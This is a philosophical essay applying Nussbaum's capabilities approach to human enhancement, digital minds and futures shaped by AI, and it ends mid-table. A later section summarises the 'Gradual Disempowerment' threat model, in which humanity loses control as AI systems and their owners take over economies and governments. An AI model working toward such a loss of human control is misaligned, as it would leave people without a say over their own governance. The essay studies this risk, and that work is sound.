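Blackford (2004), in *We Can Flourish as More than Human*, accepts Nussbaum's doubts about godlike lives and uses her list to defend enhancement. He works from an earlier version of the list, in which she describes humans as "between the beasts and the gods". He argues that we will still be between the two however much we enhance ourselves. People with greater abilities can flourish, but they will need harder projects to use those abilities on. He worries that a rich class might keep enhancements to itself, and he proposes making them widely available instead of suppressing them.

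Most of the list seems to apply to posthumans. Someone with a lifespan of 500 years can still be hungry, lonely or shut out of politics. The first item, a life of normal length, is the exception because enhancement would change what is normal.

Blackford argues that enhanced people could flourish. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for most of us. He considers three general capacities: healthspan (staying healthy and active), cognition and emotion. A posthuman has at least one of these at a level far above what anyone today could reach without new technology.

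Bostrom's main argument is that the people best placed to judge a capacity's value usually want more of it. In one study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8 percent would not give up any time alive in exchange for excellent health. Gifted musicians tend to work harder at improving than people with no ear for music. Bostrom thinks it would be odd if each improvement were worth having up to the present human maximum and worthless beyond it.

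This is reasonable evidence that another healthy year is good for a person of 90, but much weaker evidence about a life of a thousand years, because nobody has lived that long. Bostrom presents the argument as plausible rather than conclusive. He also answers a worry like Nussbaum's about limits by pointing out that a posthuman could still be vulnerable and dependent.

A defender of the species norm might object that becoming posthuman would benefit us no more than becoming a rhododendron would benefit a clover. Bostrom replies that people differ from plants because what is good for us depends partly on what we care about, or would care about under certain conditions, and we can care about abilities that our species has never had. He adds that if humans usually matured into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune, as we do when a child never develops adult abilities.

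That last point suggests that being human doesn't limit what can be good for us, as Bostrom holds. But it also suggests that whether we see someone as deprived depends on what is usual for their kind, which is close to Nussbaum's view. In any case, Nussbaum could accept that a posthuman life would be very good but deny that justice requires anyone to provide it.

### What wings would add

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh imagines that technology gives people wings. We might come to see flying as a central capability, so that taking away someone's wings would violate an entitlement. Or we might see it as a changed form of bodily integrity, which includes freedom of movement, so that a person without wings might seem to lack something she was entitled to. Wings could also be just another way of getting around, like a bicycle.

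To decide whether the list needs a new item for flight, we can ask what a person without wings is unable to do. If the city still has stairs and buses, she can go wherever she needs to, so she has freedom of movement without flying. If architects start building flats that people can enter only from the air, she loses some of that freedom, which is already on the list, and a lift would restore it. We would need a new item only if flying mattered in its own right, and not just as a way of getting around.

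Posthumans might have new emotions that matter as much to them as romantic love does to us. Bostrom compares us to children who cannot understand why adults make so much fuss about love. We could file a new emotion under Nussbaum's heading for emotions, but a posthuman who could love and grieve but never feel the new emotion might still be missing a large part of life. If central capabilities are non-tradeable, no amount of love would make up for that. Each capability we add to the list also adds a threshold that people can fail to reach.

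### Using the list to judge enhancements

Goldin wants to use the capabilities approach to set limits on enhancement. He rejects the method of the bioethicist Leon Kass, who treats widespread repugnance as evidence that something is wrong. People once felt repugnance at interracial marriage, so the feeling is a poor guide. Goldin prefers Nussbaum's method of asking what people in different cultures value in human life. An enhancement is objectionable if it destroys one of the capabilities identified this way.

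| Enhancement or treatment | Goldin's verdict | Capabilities at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Merging people into a hive mind | Prevent it | Thought, practical reason, affiliation, control over one's environment |
| Drugs or surgery that restore emotional balance | Welcome them | Emotions |
| Drugs or surgery that remove all unpleasant emotion | Reject them | Emotions |
| Genetically or surgically created super-athletes | Possibly a threat | Play |
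| Prosthetic limbs, and brain–computer interfaces that treat neurological disorders | Allow them | None |

The case against the hive mind is convincing if members can never leave, because they would lose the ability to think and choose for themselves. If they could join for an afternoon and then go home, it would be closer to Gandhi's fast, since he could still have chosen to eat. The case against super-athletes is weak because, although they might ruin professional sport, everyone else could still play football in the park.

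Goldin hopes to protect human nature, but the list does not quite do that. If a series of enhancements left everyone above every threshold, we would have no reason under his test to object, even if the resulting people were no longer human. He is also unsure about life extension. He sympathizes with Kass's view that an immortal life would not be a human one, and suggests that ageing and facing death gracefully might be exercises of basic capabilities. But someone who lived a very long life could still face death gracefully at the end of it.

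Almost everyone now values making their own choices, but Goldin worries that people who gradually connected their brains to machines might stop valuing it. A list drawn from what people value would then change too, and he says he has no answer to this. Coeckelbergh is less troubled, because he thinks technology has always changed what our capabilities mean. But the members of a hive mind who say they are content may be in the same position as the widows in the Bengal survey. We could judge their lives by our present list instead, though we would then miss any real improvements in their understanding of what matters.

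### Ten out of ten and sixty out of eighty

Even if everyone uses the same list, we have to decide how much of each capability is enough. Suppose unenhanced people have a capability level of 10, which is the threshold for humans. Enhanced people have a level of 60, but a typical life for their kind requires 80. Under a species norm, the unenhanced have enough and the enhanced are deprived, each by 20 points.

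If shortfalls have absolute priority, we have to raise one enhanced person from 60 to 61 before we raise a million unenhanced people from 10 to 50. The norm gives equally strange results when we compare futures. Ten billion unenhanced people at 10 have no shortfall, while ten billion enhanced people at 60 have a total shortfall of 200 billion points. The first future therefore ranks higher, although people in the second are six times as far above the neutral level. Thresholds that rise with a society's wealth create the same problem.

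It may also be unclear who belongs to which kind. Goldin notes that biologists disagree about where one species ends and another begins, and that posthumans may consider themselves human. If they are human, perhaps 80 is the threshold for all of us, and unenhanced people would count as severely deprived even though nothing in their own lives had gotten worse.

Using the human threshold of 10 for everyone avoids these results, but it leaves the enhanced person at 60 with no claim to more. This is easier to accept than it may seem, because the only claim she loses is to be as capable as others of her kind. A surgeon who carelessly lowered her from 80 to 60 would still have harmed her, just as a thief harms a millionaire. And because Nussbaum's capabilities are separate, a brilliant posthuman who cannot vote is below the threshold for political control.

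But a threshold of 10 may be too low for unenhanced people if they have to live alongside enhanced ones. Suppose a person needs to be at 20 to find a job or follow a political debate in a mixed society. If the threshold is whatever it takes to function as an equal, as Elizabeth Anderson holds, the unenhanced are 10 points short, while the enhanced have enough. This also fits Nussbaum's reasoning about Sesha well, since Sesha needs help partly because of the community she lives in.

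Society could meet this claim by enhancing people or by changing what participation requires. If enhanced politicians debated too fast for anyone else to follow, parliament could make them slow down. But such a threshold gives the enhanced a reason to move away and found their own city. Anyone there who could not keep up with 60 points would have a claim against the other residents. The people left behind would lose their claim to 20 points if they could once again manage with 10. To stop the enhanced from escaping their obligations by leaving, we would need a minimum that everyone can claim wherever they live.

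Basing entitlements on each individual's potential would avoid having to define a species or a society. But an enhanced person who could reach 80 would again come before someone who can reach only 10, and parents could strengthen their children's claims by enhancing their potential. Sesha would have no claim beyond what she can already do, which is the result Nussbaum introduced the species norm to prevent.

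| Standard | Unenhanced person at 10 | Enhanced person at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Species norms of 10 and 80 | Has enough | 20 short |
| One threshold of 10 | Has enough | Has enough |
| One threshold of 80 | 70 short | 20 short |
| A shared society that requires 20 | 10 short | Has enough |
| Individual potentials of 10 and 80 | Has enough | 20 short |

The most defensible arrangement is probably a common minimum for all persons and a higher threshold for people in societies that demand more. The species norm would still be useful for animals, which cannot participate as equals in any human society. Only the common minimum should count as a fixed standard for comparing futures. It would rank ten billion people at 60 neither higher nor lower than ten billion at 10.

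### Would enhanced people matter more?

So far we have assumed, as Bostrom does, that everyone has the same moral status, meaning that their interests and rights count equally. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that enhancement could create "post-persons", whose moral status would be higher than ours. He argues that creating them would be wrong because it might then be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for the benefit of post-persons, for example in lethal medical experiments.

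Others doubt that status could rise in this way. *Weak transhumanism*, a paper on moderate and radical enhancement, cites Allen Buchanan's argument that it could not, and J. Gray's argument that radical enhancement might even lower it. Buchanan favours the view that everyone who qualifies as a person has full and equal status. David DeGrazia objects that if one threshold separates persons from other animals, a second might separate post-persons from us. He tentatively prefers to give all sentient beings the same status and to let differences in their interests justify differences in treatment.

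Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to Agar's claim that post-persons are possible but denies that creating them would necessarily be wrong. Agar argues that we would probably be worse off if post-persons existed, just as rhesus monkeys are worse off because humans exist. Douglas points out that humans often mistreat monkeys, while Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only in morally justified ways. If morality required them to compensate us for any harm, we might not be worse off overall.

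Even if creating post-persons harmed us, Douglas thinks the value of their lives could outweigh the harm. He imagines an observer deciding whether to create persons in a world that has only animals. Persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many would have rich lives of their own, and it is not clear that creating them would be wrong. Nussbaum cannot easily use this argument. A threshold standard gives us no reason to create people just because their lives would be rich, and her principle that each person is an end rules out lethal experiments on some people for the benefit of others.

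Equal moral status does not remove the conflict over resources. In *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (2012), Douglas notes that on DeGrazia's view we may owe some beings more because they have more or stronger interests, even though their status is no higher, so DeGrazia can agree that we should normally save a human before a dog. By the same reasoning, enhanced people might have a claim to sophisticated medical treatment at the expense of basic treatment for everyone else. The species norm has the same result, since it puts the person at 60 ahead of the person at 10 while treating them as equals. A common minimum prevents this only if people need the basic treatment to reach that minimum.

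## Can the approach apply to digital beings?

Unlike enhanced people, a digital being (a mind that runs on a computer) might have no human parents and no body that can go hungry. Some digital beings could be copies of human brains, and others entirely new designs. Nussbaum has already extended her theory from humans to animals, so her conditions for including an animal are a natural place to start.

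### Sentience and striving

In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum understands injustice as wrongfully blocking a creature's significant striving, deliberately or through negligence. *Boundaries of Consideration* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) quotes her conditions for this kind of striving. The creature has to perceive the world, want things, and move in response to both, and its perceptions and desires have to feel like something to it. In short, it has to be sentient, which Nussbaum describes in Clearer Thinking's interview *The capabilities approach to welfare* (2023) as having "someone at home in there".

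Nussbaum mentions machines mainly as a contrast, writing that the creatures she means are "not just automata". Engster (2025), in *Nussbaum's Book of Wonders*, gives the example of a wind-up toy, which isn't harmed when someone stops it from racing off a table because it has no ends of its own. When an interviewer suggested that someone could build an automaton that tries to avoid pain, Nussbaum replied that careful experiments on fish distinguish felt pain from the behaviour of an automaton.

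Her conditions would exclude a machine only if it had no feelings. Laukyte (2013), in *The capabilities approach as a bridge between animals and robots*, argues by analogy with animals that future robots could have entitlements. If what matters is what an agent can do to live a dignified life, it should not matter that the agent is a robot.

### Why behaviour is poor evidence in a machine

Behavioural experiments provide weaker evidence of feeling in machines than in animals. Godfrey-Smith describes one in which bumblebees avoided heated feeders, but less so when those feeders held sweeter food. Biologists regard such trade-offs as evidence of felt pain. A programmer could get the same behaviour by subtracting a penalty for heat from a reward for sugar, and hardly anyone would think the program was in pain. A chatbot trained on human writing can also describe pain fluently, whether or not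 it feels any.

We could look at how a machine works instead, but philosophers disagree about what to look for. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that the right computational structure can produce consciousness in silicon as well as in neurons. In a familiar argument for this view, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person's behaviour would not change, so it would be strange if their experience faded. Godfrey-Smith replies that artificial parts might do the same job in outline but not in fine detail, and that the detail may matter. He still expects machines built more like brains to be borderline cases before long, as some simple animals are.

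Bostrom and Shulman, who are more open to machine consciousness, wrote in 2023 that it was not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems were at all conscious. AI systems have become much more capable since then, but if a system without feelings could do the same things, this does little to settle the question.

Nussbaum favours caution when we are unsure whether an animal is sentient. OpenGlobalRights' *The radical implications of justice for animals* raises the question of whether caution should apply to any chance of moral standing or only to a non-negligible one. The answer could matter a great deal for AI. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told 80,000 Hours that there could one day be more AI systems than insects, of which there are quintillions.

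Suppose there are a trillion copies of one system, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that systems of this design are sentient. The expected number of sentient copies is a billion, close to the 1.2 billion people the United Nations counts as poor. But either all the copies are sentient or none are, so there is a 99.9 percent chance that anything we spend on their welfare benefits nobody.

We could avoid this gamble by not building such systems. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* proposes that we avoid designing AIs whose moral status is unclear. A threshold standard gives us no reason to object. But the proposal will be difficult to follow if sentience comes in degrees, as Godfrey-Smith thinks likely, because the moral status of some systems will then remain unclear however much we learn about them.

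### Striving without feeling

Engster thinks Nussbaum should drop the sentience condition and ask only whether a living being shows purposeful striving. Sharks, spiders and trees all strive towards their own kinds of flourishing, and he sees no reason to require a point of view as well. Godfrey-Smith agrees that organisms can pursue their own good without feeling anything. In one experiment, evening primroses produced sweeter nectar within three minutes of exposure to a recording of a flying bee.

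Engster restricts his test to living things. But a program that revises its plan when the first attempt fails seems at least as purposeful as a sunflower. Without the sentience condition, we would have to either include many ordinary machines or explain why being alive matters so much.

A similar argument about well-being starts from the view, held by some philosophers, that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that we can treat preferences as part of the best explanation of goal-directed behaviour. A digital mind could then have preferences, and perhaps well-being, without being conscious. But a thermostat might also have a little well-being on this account. Defenders of the view can respond by requiring more complex preferences, or preferences that the being endorses.

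Nussbaum has less reason to accept this argument, because she never thought satisfying preferences was enough. She also has a good reason to keep the sentience condition when comparing futures. Without it, a future of only unfeeling machines that achieved their goals might count as one in which everyone has enough.

### The ten capabilities on a computer

Nussbaum keeps the same general headings for animals but fills in the details differently for each species. Dolphins, for example, need a large pod, while parrots can do well alone or in pairs. The table is an attempt to do the same for a digital being, assuming it is sentient and can reason about its own life.

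| Capability | Does it carry over? | What it might require |
|---|---|---|
| Life | With a new meaning | Protection from deletion, and a guarantee of being restarted after a pause |
| Bodily health | Mostly lapses | No food or medicine, but reliable power and undamaged data |
| Bodily integrity | With a new meaning | No copying, editing or moving without consent |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Yes, with a new limit | Education, information and free expression |
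| Emotions | Depends on the design | Freedom to form attachments, and no built-in terror |
| Practical reason | Yes | Forming and revising its own aims |
| Affiliation | Yes | Company, and treatment as an equal |
| Other species | May lapse | Contact with the living world, if this means anything to it |
| Play | Depends on the design | Time away from assigned tasks |
| Control over one's environment | Yes, but copying complicates voting | A political say, property, and the right to refuse work |

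The capability of life needs a new meaning for digital beings because they can stop without dying. A program paused for a century could resume mid-thought, though its friends might be gone. Deletion is more like death. Nussbaum argues that death harms an animal when it interrupts projects the animal is aware of and values. She suspects that fish live in the present and lose little from a painless death. By the same reasoning, deletion would harm a digital being with plans for next year, but perhaps not one that lived entirely in the present.

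Digital minds would need stronger protection of their integrity than humans do. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could imprison, alter or copy a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone outside noticing. If software contains a mind, pirating it could amount to kidnapping. They add that the law might have to limit a powerful AI's freedom of thought, because the AI might create conscious beings within its own mind and mistreat them.

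In the Los Angeles Times' *Embracing a new philosophy that demands dignity and justice for animals* (2022), Nussbaum describes human powers as the equipment of "a mortal and vulnerable animal". A digital being would not be an animal and might not be mortal in the usual way, but it would be very vulnerable to whoever controlled its hardware. Control over its environment might therefore matter more to it than to us.

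We should be slow to conclude that a capability has lapsed. A company that wanted its digital workers to work all day would have an obvious interest in finding that they didn't need play.

### A being without a species

We can check such a claim about an animal against the form of life typical of its species, which Nussbaum calls the species norm. A newly designed mind may be the only one of its kind, so there may be no norm to check the claim against.

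Nussbaum's account of human dignity is also hard to apply to new kinds of beings. Cano Rodríguez (2024) writes in *Building, disassembling, and reconstructing humans' entitlement to a dignified life* that Nussbaum requires a person to have human parents and at least a minimal capacity for activity. He objects that the first humans had no human parents, and suggests requiring human genes instead. A digital copy of a woman's brain would have no genes, but it might remember her childhood and miss her friends, so it is hard to believe that it would lack her entitlements.

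Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Under this principle, the brain copy would count as a person, and we could use the human norm as a guide to what it needs. The principle helps less with a new design that has no human counterpart.

Shulman and Bostrom mention that a digital mind might have a telos, or essential purpose, set by its creator's intentions. If this purpose also determined what the mind was entitled to, a company could build a mind to sort parcels and owe it only parcels to sort. We don't accept this reasoning about animals. Breeders have produced dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe, and the fact that this is typical of the breed doesn't excuse it.

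The common minimum for all persons, which seemed the best standard for posthumans, works better here because it doesn't depend on what kind of being someone is. Any digital being that can reason about its own life would be entitled to it. However, this gives manufacturers a reason to build minds that feel but cannot form their own aims, since those minds might not count as persons.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that we would probably owe more to AIs we created than to human strangers, much as parents owe more to their children. Parents who deliberately gave a child very limited abilities could not use those limits to excuse giving the child less. The comparison is imperfect because a mind with greater abilities might have been a different mind (the non-identity problem). Regulating what companies may build would be simpler, for example by prohibiting sentient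 minds designed to fall just short of being persons.

### Wants chosen by the maker

A designer could also give a mind desires that are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, and another that wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. If well-being consists in getting what you want, these minds have excellent lives.

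The widows in the Bengal survey reported few health problems, but independent evidence indicated that widows' health was poor. A designed mind may have no such hidden problems. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a human engineered to have certain desires might have other inclinations that those desires suppressed, while a digital mind could be free of this conflict. They add that programmers have to give the mind some set of preferences, so there is no natural default to leave alone. They therefore think that designing an AI's motivations is not wrong in general.

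However, they do not think an AI's consent is always enough, because a designer can engineer consent. An unusually compliant mind could also copy itself many times to meet the demand for such workers, creating an enormous exploited underclass. They advise against making minds whose lives will probably be wretched, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

Nussbaum's approach handles digital beings better than a standard based on satisfaction. Suppose a digital mind loves sorting parcels and does nothing else. Under her approach, we would ask whether it can stop, learn about other ways to live, and take up something new. If it cannot, it falls below the threshold, however happy it is.

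The harder case is a mind that is free to stop working with parcels but was designed never to want to. It did not choose its wants, but parents do not choose to love their newborn child either. We could require that the mind be able to find out why it has its wants, examine them and change them. This would rule out crude manipulation, but a skilled designer could still make a mind that approves of its love of parcels every time it examines it. It is therefore unclear whether this mind has the real opportunities that Nussbaum's approach requires.

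### Beings that gain far more than we do

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. Someone who wanted to maximize total well-being would have to sacrifice everyone else to them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could really be like this, and call such minds "super-beneficiaries". Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways a digital mind could get more well-being than a human from the same resources.

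- **Cost**: a digital mind needs no food or housing. If the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life.
- **Speed**: a mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours would experience a thousand years in one calendar year.
- **Pleasure**: evolution may have made human pain more intense than human pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Designers could make a mind's pleasures as intense as our worst pains.

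Suppose one unit of resources raises a human's well-being by 1 point and a digital being's by 1,000 points. Both are at 6, the threshold is 10, and we have five units. A maximizer would give all five units to the digital being, raising its well-being by 5,000 points and leaving the human at 6. But the digital being needs only 0.004 units to reach 10, and the human needs four, so under a threshold standard both can have enough, with almost one unit left over.

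A threshold can also limit claims to a longer life. If every person is entitled to 80 years of experience, a mind running a thousand times faster than ours will reach that threshold in about 29 days. It may still have excellent reasons to want more, but it will no longer have the special claim of someone below the threshold.

### A billion thresholds

These limits apply to each being separately, so they do not cap the number of beings that can have claims. In the last example, a thousand digital beings at 6 would need four of the five units to reach the threshold, leaving one for the human. A billion of them would need four million units. Under Nussbaum's full list of ten capabilities, they would also have ten billion separate thresholds to reach.

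A unit spent on digital beings removes 1,000 points of shortfall, while a unit spent on the human removes one. To minimize the total shortfall, we would have to bring every digital being up to 10 before helping the human at all. Squaring the shortfalls barely helps the human, who would take priority only once each digital being was within about 0.004 points of the threshold.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds had as strong a claim as humans to a universal basic income, rapid copying could soon exhaust the budget. But it is unclear whether an exact copy would be a new person or the same person running twice. If it is the same person, perhaps the copies should share one set of entitlements. This view is plausible for the first few minutes after copying, but much less so after the copies have spent ten years in different jobs and made different friends.

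Companies might also replace digital workers as often as they now update software. Suppose a company deletes its digital worker every month and installs a newer one. In 80 years it will have used 960 workers. If every month is equally good, total well-being is the same as if one worker had lived for 80 years. But if the workers are persons entitled to a full life, the two cases are very different under a threshold standard, because each of the 960 died after a month.

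Problems with voting are harder to fix with money. In a town with a thousand humans, a single digital resident could make 1,999 copies of itself. If every resident had a vote, the digital residents would control two thirds of the votes, and elections would depend on who could afford the most hardware. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a being which copies itself might have to share its voting power with the copies. That would protect the humans but leave each digital resident with a two-thousandth of a vote, which is hardly a real say in politics. Unlike a child, each copy would at least remember agreeing to the arrangement. But if the original was designed to be compliant, we can't infer much from its agreement.

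It would be better to prevent the conflict by regulating copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would surely restrict the machine's use, so similar restrictions on digital minds need not be discriminatory. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a quota, or a bond large enough to meet each new being's needs. The bond fits a threshold standard well, because whoever creates a being must pay in advance to bring it up to the thresholds. Nussbaum's list includes choice in reproduction, but it is hard to see why that choice should extend to creating people whose entitlements nobody can meet.

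Many people who think that good new lives make the world better would see failing to create super-beneficiaries as a catastrophe, but under Nussbaum's standard that failure would deprive nobody of anything.

### Comparing very different minds

To add up well-being across humans and digital beings, we need to measure both on the same scale, and choices alone do not provide one. Shulman and Bostrom explain that a mind would make the same choices if we multiplied all the numbers representing its preferences by a thousand, so we cannot tell from its choices whether it wants things more strongly than we do. We could give every mind's preferences equal influence, but then a digital thermostat might count as much as a person.

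Thresholds seem to require less comparison between beings. We can check whether a digital being can refuse work, or whether anyone can delete it at will, without knowing how its pleasures compare with ours. If every being in a future has all ten capabilities, we can say so without measuring their welfare on a common scale.

The human and digital scales have to be compared when some beings fall short of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 on both scales. In one future, a human is at 10 and a digital being is at 6, a shortfall of 4. In another, the human is at 5 and the digital being is at 10, a shortfall of 5. The first future is better if a point matters equally on both scales, but if one point on the digital being's scale matters as much as ten on the human's, the shortfalls become 40 and 5, and the second is better.

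We could avoid this by counting how many beings fall short, which is one in each future whatever scale we use. But the count would ignore how severe each shortfall is and give very different minds equal weight. Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds as simple as an insect's, which could be cheap to produce in vast numbers. If such minds were sentient and each had its own threshold, a trillion of them falling slightly short would outweigh eight billion destitute humans. To reject that result, we would have to say how much a simple mind's shortfall matters compared with a human's.

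## What would sufficiency targets imply for a future shaped by AI?

People already use AI systems to study, work and look after their health, so several capability theorists have asked how AI changes what people can do and be. They write mainly about present systems, but their accounts also help us judge futures in which AI does most of the work.

### What people expect from AI

The UN Development Programme's 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*, argues that trying to predict AI's effects is self-defeating, because they depend on choices people have yet to make. It calls on governments to favour AI that adds to what workers can do, steer research towards socially useful ends, and invest in education and health. Its main example is radiology, where many people expected job losses when AI became good at reading scans a decade ago, but demand for radiologists is as high as ever.

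The evidence on public attitudes comes from UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), which covered 21 countries with 63 percent of the world's population. Between November 2024 and January 2025, interviewers asked more than 21,000 people 19 questions, mostly by randomized telephone polling. About a fifth of respondents were already using AI. Sixty-one percent expected AI to augment their own work, 51 percent expected it to automate their work, and nearly four in ten expected both.

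The survey also asked people how much control they felt they had over their lives, and how much they expected to have in five years as AI became part of everyday life. Older people expected to lose more control than younger people did. Control over one's life is close to what Nussbaum means by practical reason, but the survey measured only how much control people feel they have. Someone whose news, friends and purchases all come from a recommendation system may feel entirely in control, just as the widows in the Bengal survey reported few health problems.

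UNDP asks whether AI expands people's choices but sets no level that each person should reach. The Human Development Index has a cutoff of 0.800 for "very high" development, but it applies to national averages, so a country can pass while many of its people cannot read. Even the averages are now rising slowly. According to Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low; 2030 target slips to 2060*, UNDP's 2026 report found that the global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, a fifth of its usual annual gain before the pandemic. Meanwhile, the world economy grew at its historical rate of about 2.3 percent a year.

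### When an AI system wrongs someone

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) makes the most exact use of thresholds. London and Heidari wanted a definition of benefit that AI developers could not satisfy just by selling something. Their model applies to any person affected by an AI system.

1. List every combination of functionings the person could choose, given her resources, her own characteristics and the society she lives in. Call this set *Q*.
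2. Rate her access to each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities under each combination, and keep the combinations that reach all ten minimums. Call this smaller set *Q*\*.
3. Find the combinations in *Q* that no other combination beats by her own considered values. Call these her best available lives.

An interaction with the system is permissible only if it meets two conditions. First, it must not empty *Q*\*, meaning she must still have at least one way to live above every threshold at once. Second, for each of her best available lives, she must still have an option at least as good by her own values.

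Suppose there are only two capabilities, health and control over one's surroundings, with a threshold of 5 for each. Rosa, who is 85, can live alone (6 for health, 8 for control), with her daughter (8 and 5), or in a care home (9 and 3). Her daughter installs a monitoring system in Rosa's flat and threatens to stop helping her if she switches it off. Living alone now scores 7 and 4. Rosa can still move in with her daughter, which meets both thresholds, so *Q*\* is not empty. But if she values her independence most and none of her remaining options is as good, the monitoring violates the other condition. If she couldn't move in with her daughter, the monitoring would violate both conditions.

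London and Heidari distinguish meaningful benefits from trivial ones. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone gives most people a trivial benefit. A system that helps someone with a failing memory plan meals and shop can give her a meaningful one, because it protects her health and independence. They use the same model to describe paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. One party dominates another person when it has so much power over her information or circumstances that she does what it wants, whatever her own values are.

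The model captures non-tradeability well, but unlike Nussbaum, it lets the minimums depend on a person's characteristics, so someone with a profound disability may have lower ones. Nussbaum refused to lower them for Sesha Kittay. The conditions also mainly protect people who already have enough. If *Q*\* is empty to begin with, London and Heidari say that developers must at least not make the person's access worse, which is much less than Nussbaum would ask of a government.

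Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, look for the point in a system's design where people lose out. A bicycle gives people more freedom of movement in the Netherlands than in a desert, because the Netherlands has cycle paths. Capability theorists call circumstances like the presence of cycle paths conversion factors. Ratti and Graves argue that developers often assume conversion factors their users don't have. One widely used American algorithm used spending on patients' care to estimate how ill they were. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because spending reflects illness only among people who can get care.

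Ratti and Graves propose an audit in which developers document how they built a system, software flags the passages that bear on conversion factors, and ethicists or social scientists discuss the results with the developers. If a company used AI to choose which diabetic patients should get free meals, auditors might ask whether it had assumed that every patient owned a freezer. The audit is practical, but it shows whether a system expands or restricts a capability, while a sufficiency target must also specify how much of that capability is enough. Ratti and Graves note that it is unclear where Nussbaum's thresholds lie.

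### Is access to AI an entitlement?

Buccella (2022) argues in *"AI for all" is a matter of social justice* that a just society has to give everyone access to AI if AI can help people reach the thresholds. On her view, granting people a capability means giving them access to whatever they need to use it or to choose not to. Some technologies change what people need, and she thinks AI has already done this for several of Nussbaum's capabilities, including health, affiliation and control over one's environment.

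Buccella imagines an alien who settles in a city where bicycles are the only transport. To get around, the alien must be able to obtain a bicycle (practical access) and learn how bicycles work (intellectual access). Similarly, a patient from an ethnic minority whose doctor follows an AI recommendation should be able to find out whether the system learned from data about people like her. Otherwise she cannot make an informed decision to accept or refuse the treatment. Buccella does not expect every patient to study algorithms, so she makes public authorities responsible for holding this knowledge and keeping refusal possible.

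Most of Buccella's examples show that AI is useful for a capability, which is weaker than showing that people need it. Drones can help protect endangered animals, but a person can live in relation to nature without one. Buccella admits that she has no exact criterion for when AI has transformed a capability. Adam Smith's example of the linen shirt suggests one. The labourer needed the shirt because other people had come to expect it, and people will need AI in the same way if employers or clinics stop dealing with anyone who doesn't use it. The right to decline AI will then also be of little use unless somebody pays to keep an alternative available, such as a human doctor or a paper application form.

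### Small steps towards losing control

Judging AI systems one at a time may also miss what they do together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and governments now serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Most people have money because firms need their work, and firms make what people want in order to earn that money.

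Governments have needed people too, as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this need is a major reason states built schools and extended political rights. A state that could tax the profits of AI companies, and use machines to run its offices and army, would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Citizens could try to protect their economic position through politics, but the companies would be using their growing wealth to influence politics at the same time.

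London and Heidari's conditions might not stop this process until very late. Suppose everyone's political say is at 9, the threshold is 5, and each decision to replace people with AI lowers it by 0.005. After 800 decisions, everyone's say is exactly 5, so nobody is below the threshold yet. The next decision takes everyone below it and violates the first condition, although it does no more damage than any of the others. The second condition would rule out earlier decisions only if people's best available lives, by their own values, depended on having more political say. Their model is designed to assess a person's options at the time of an interaction, so we would need to add a limit on the combined effect of many interactions. That would be a job for a government, but governments are among the institutions that people may be losing control of.

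UNDP disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether people will remain useful. UNDP says that people will always do some things better than machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, while AI may come to do almost all cognitive work better than we can. The example of the radiologists is good evidence about the past ten years, but weak evidence about systems that could also talk to patients and plan their treatment.

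*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stopped while companies still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some of their bargaining power. Pensioners are another reason for doubt, since they keep their votes and often considerable influence after employers stop needing them, but they live in states that still depend on other citizens. Nobody has seen a democracy that could do without nearly all of its people, so we should be wary of relying on the goodwill of such a state.

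Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This clearly fails Nussbaum's standard. In the relative case, people stay rich, perhaps through a basic income, while nearly all economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls below present levels. A threshold theorist would object if people no longer had a say in how they are governed, because they are entitled to one. But people who govern themselves securely may still have enough, even if they command only a thousandth of the world's resources.

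### Three futures compared

Maximizers and threshold theorists are likely to disagree about three futures. In Abundance, a case of relative disempowerment, ten billion people live in luxury, but AI systems and their owners make every important decision and nobody else can change the result. In Slow Growth, the economy grows much less, and ten billion people have all ten central capabilities. In Digital Contentment, ten trillion digital minds have replaced humanity. They enjoy what they do, but each runs alone and cannot refuse its task or choose another. We use the same well-being scale as before, with 0 as neutral, and assume for now that the digital minds are sentient and that the ten capabilities apply to them.

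| | Abundance | Slow Growth | Digital Contentment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of individuals | 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 trillion |
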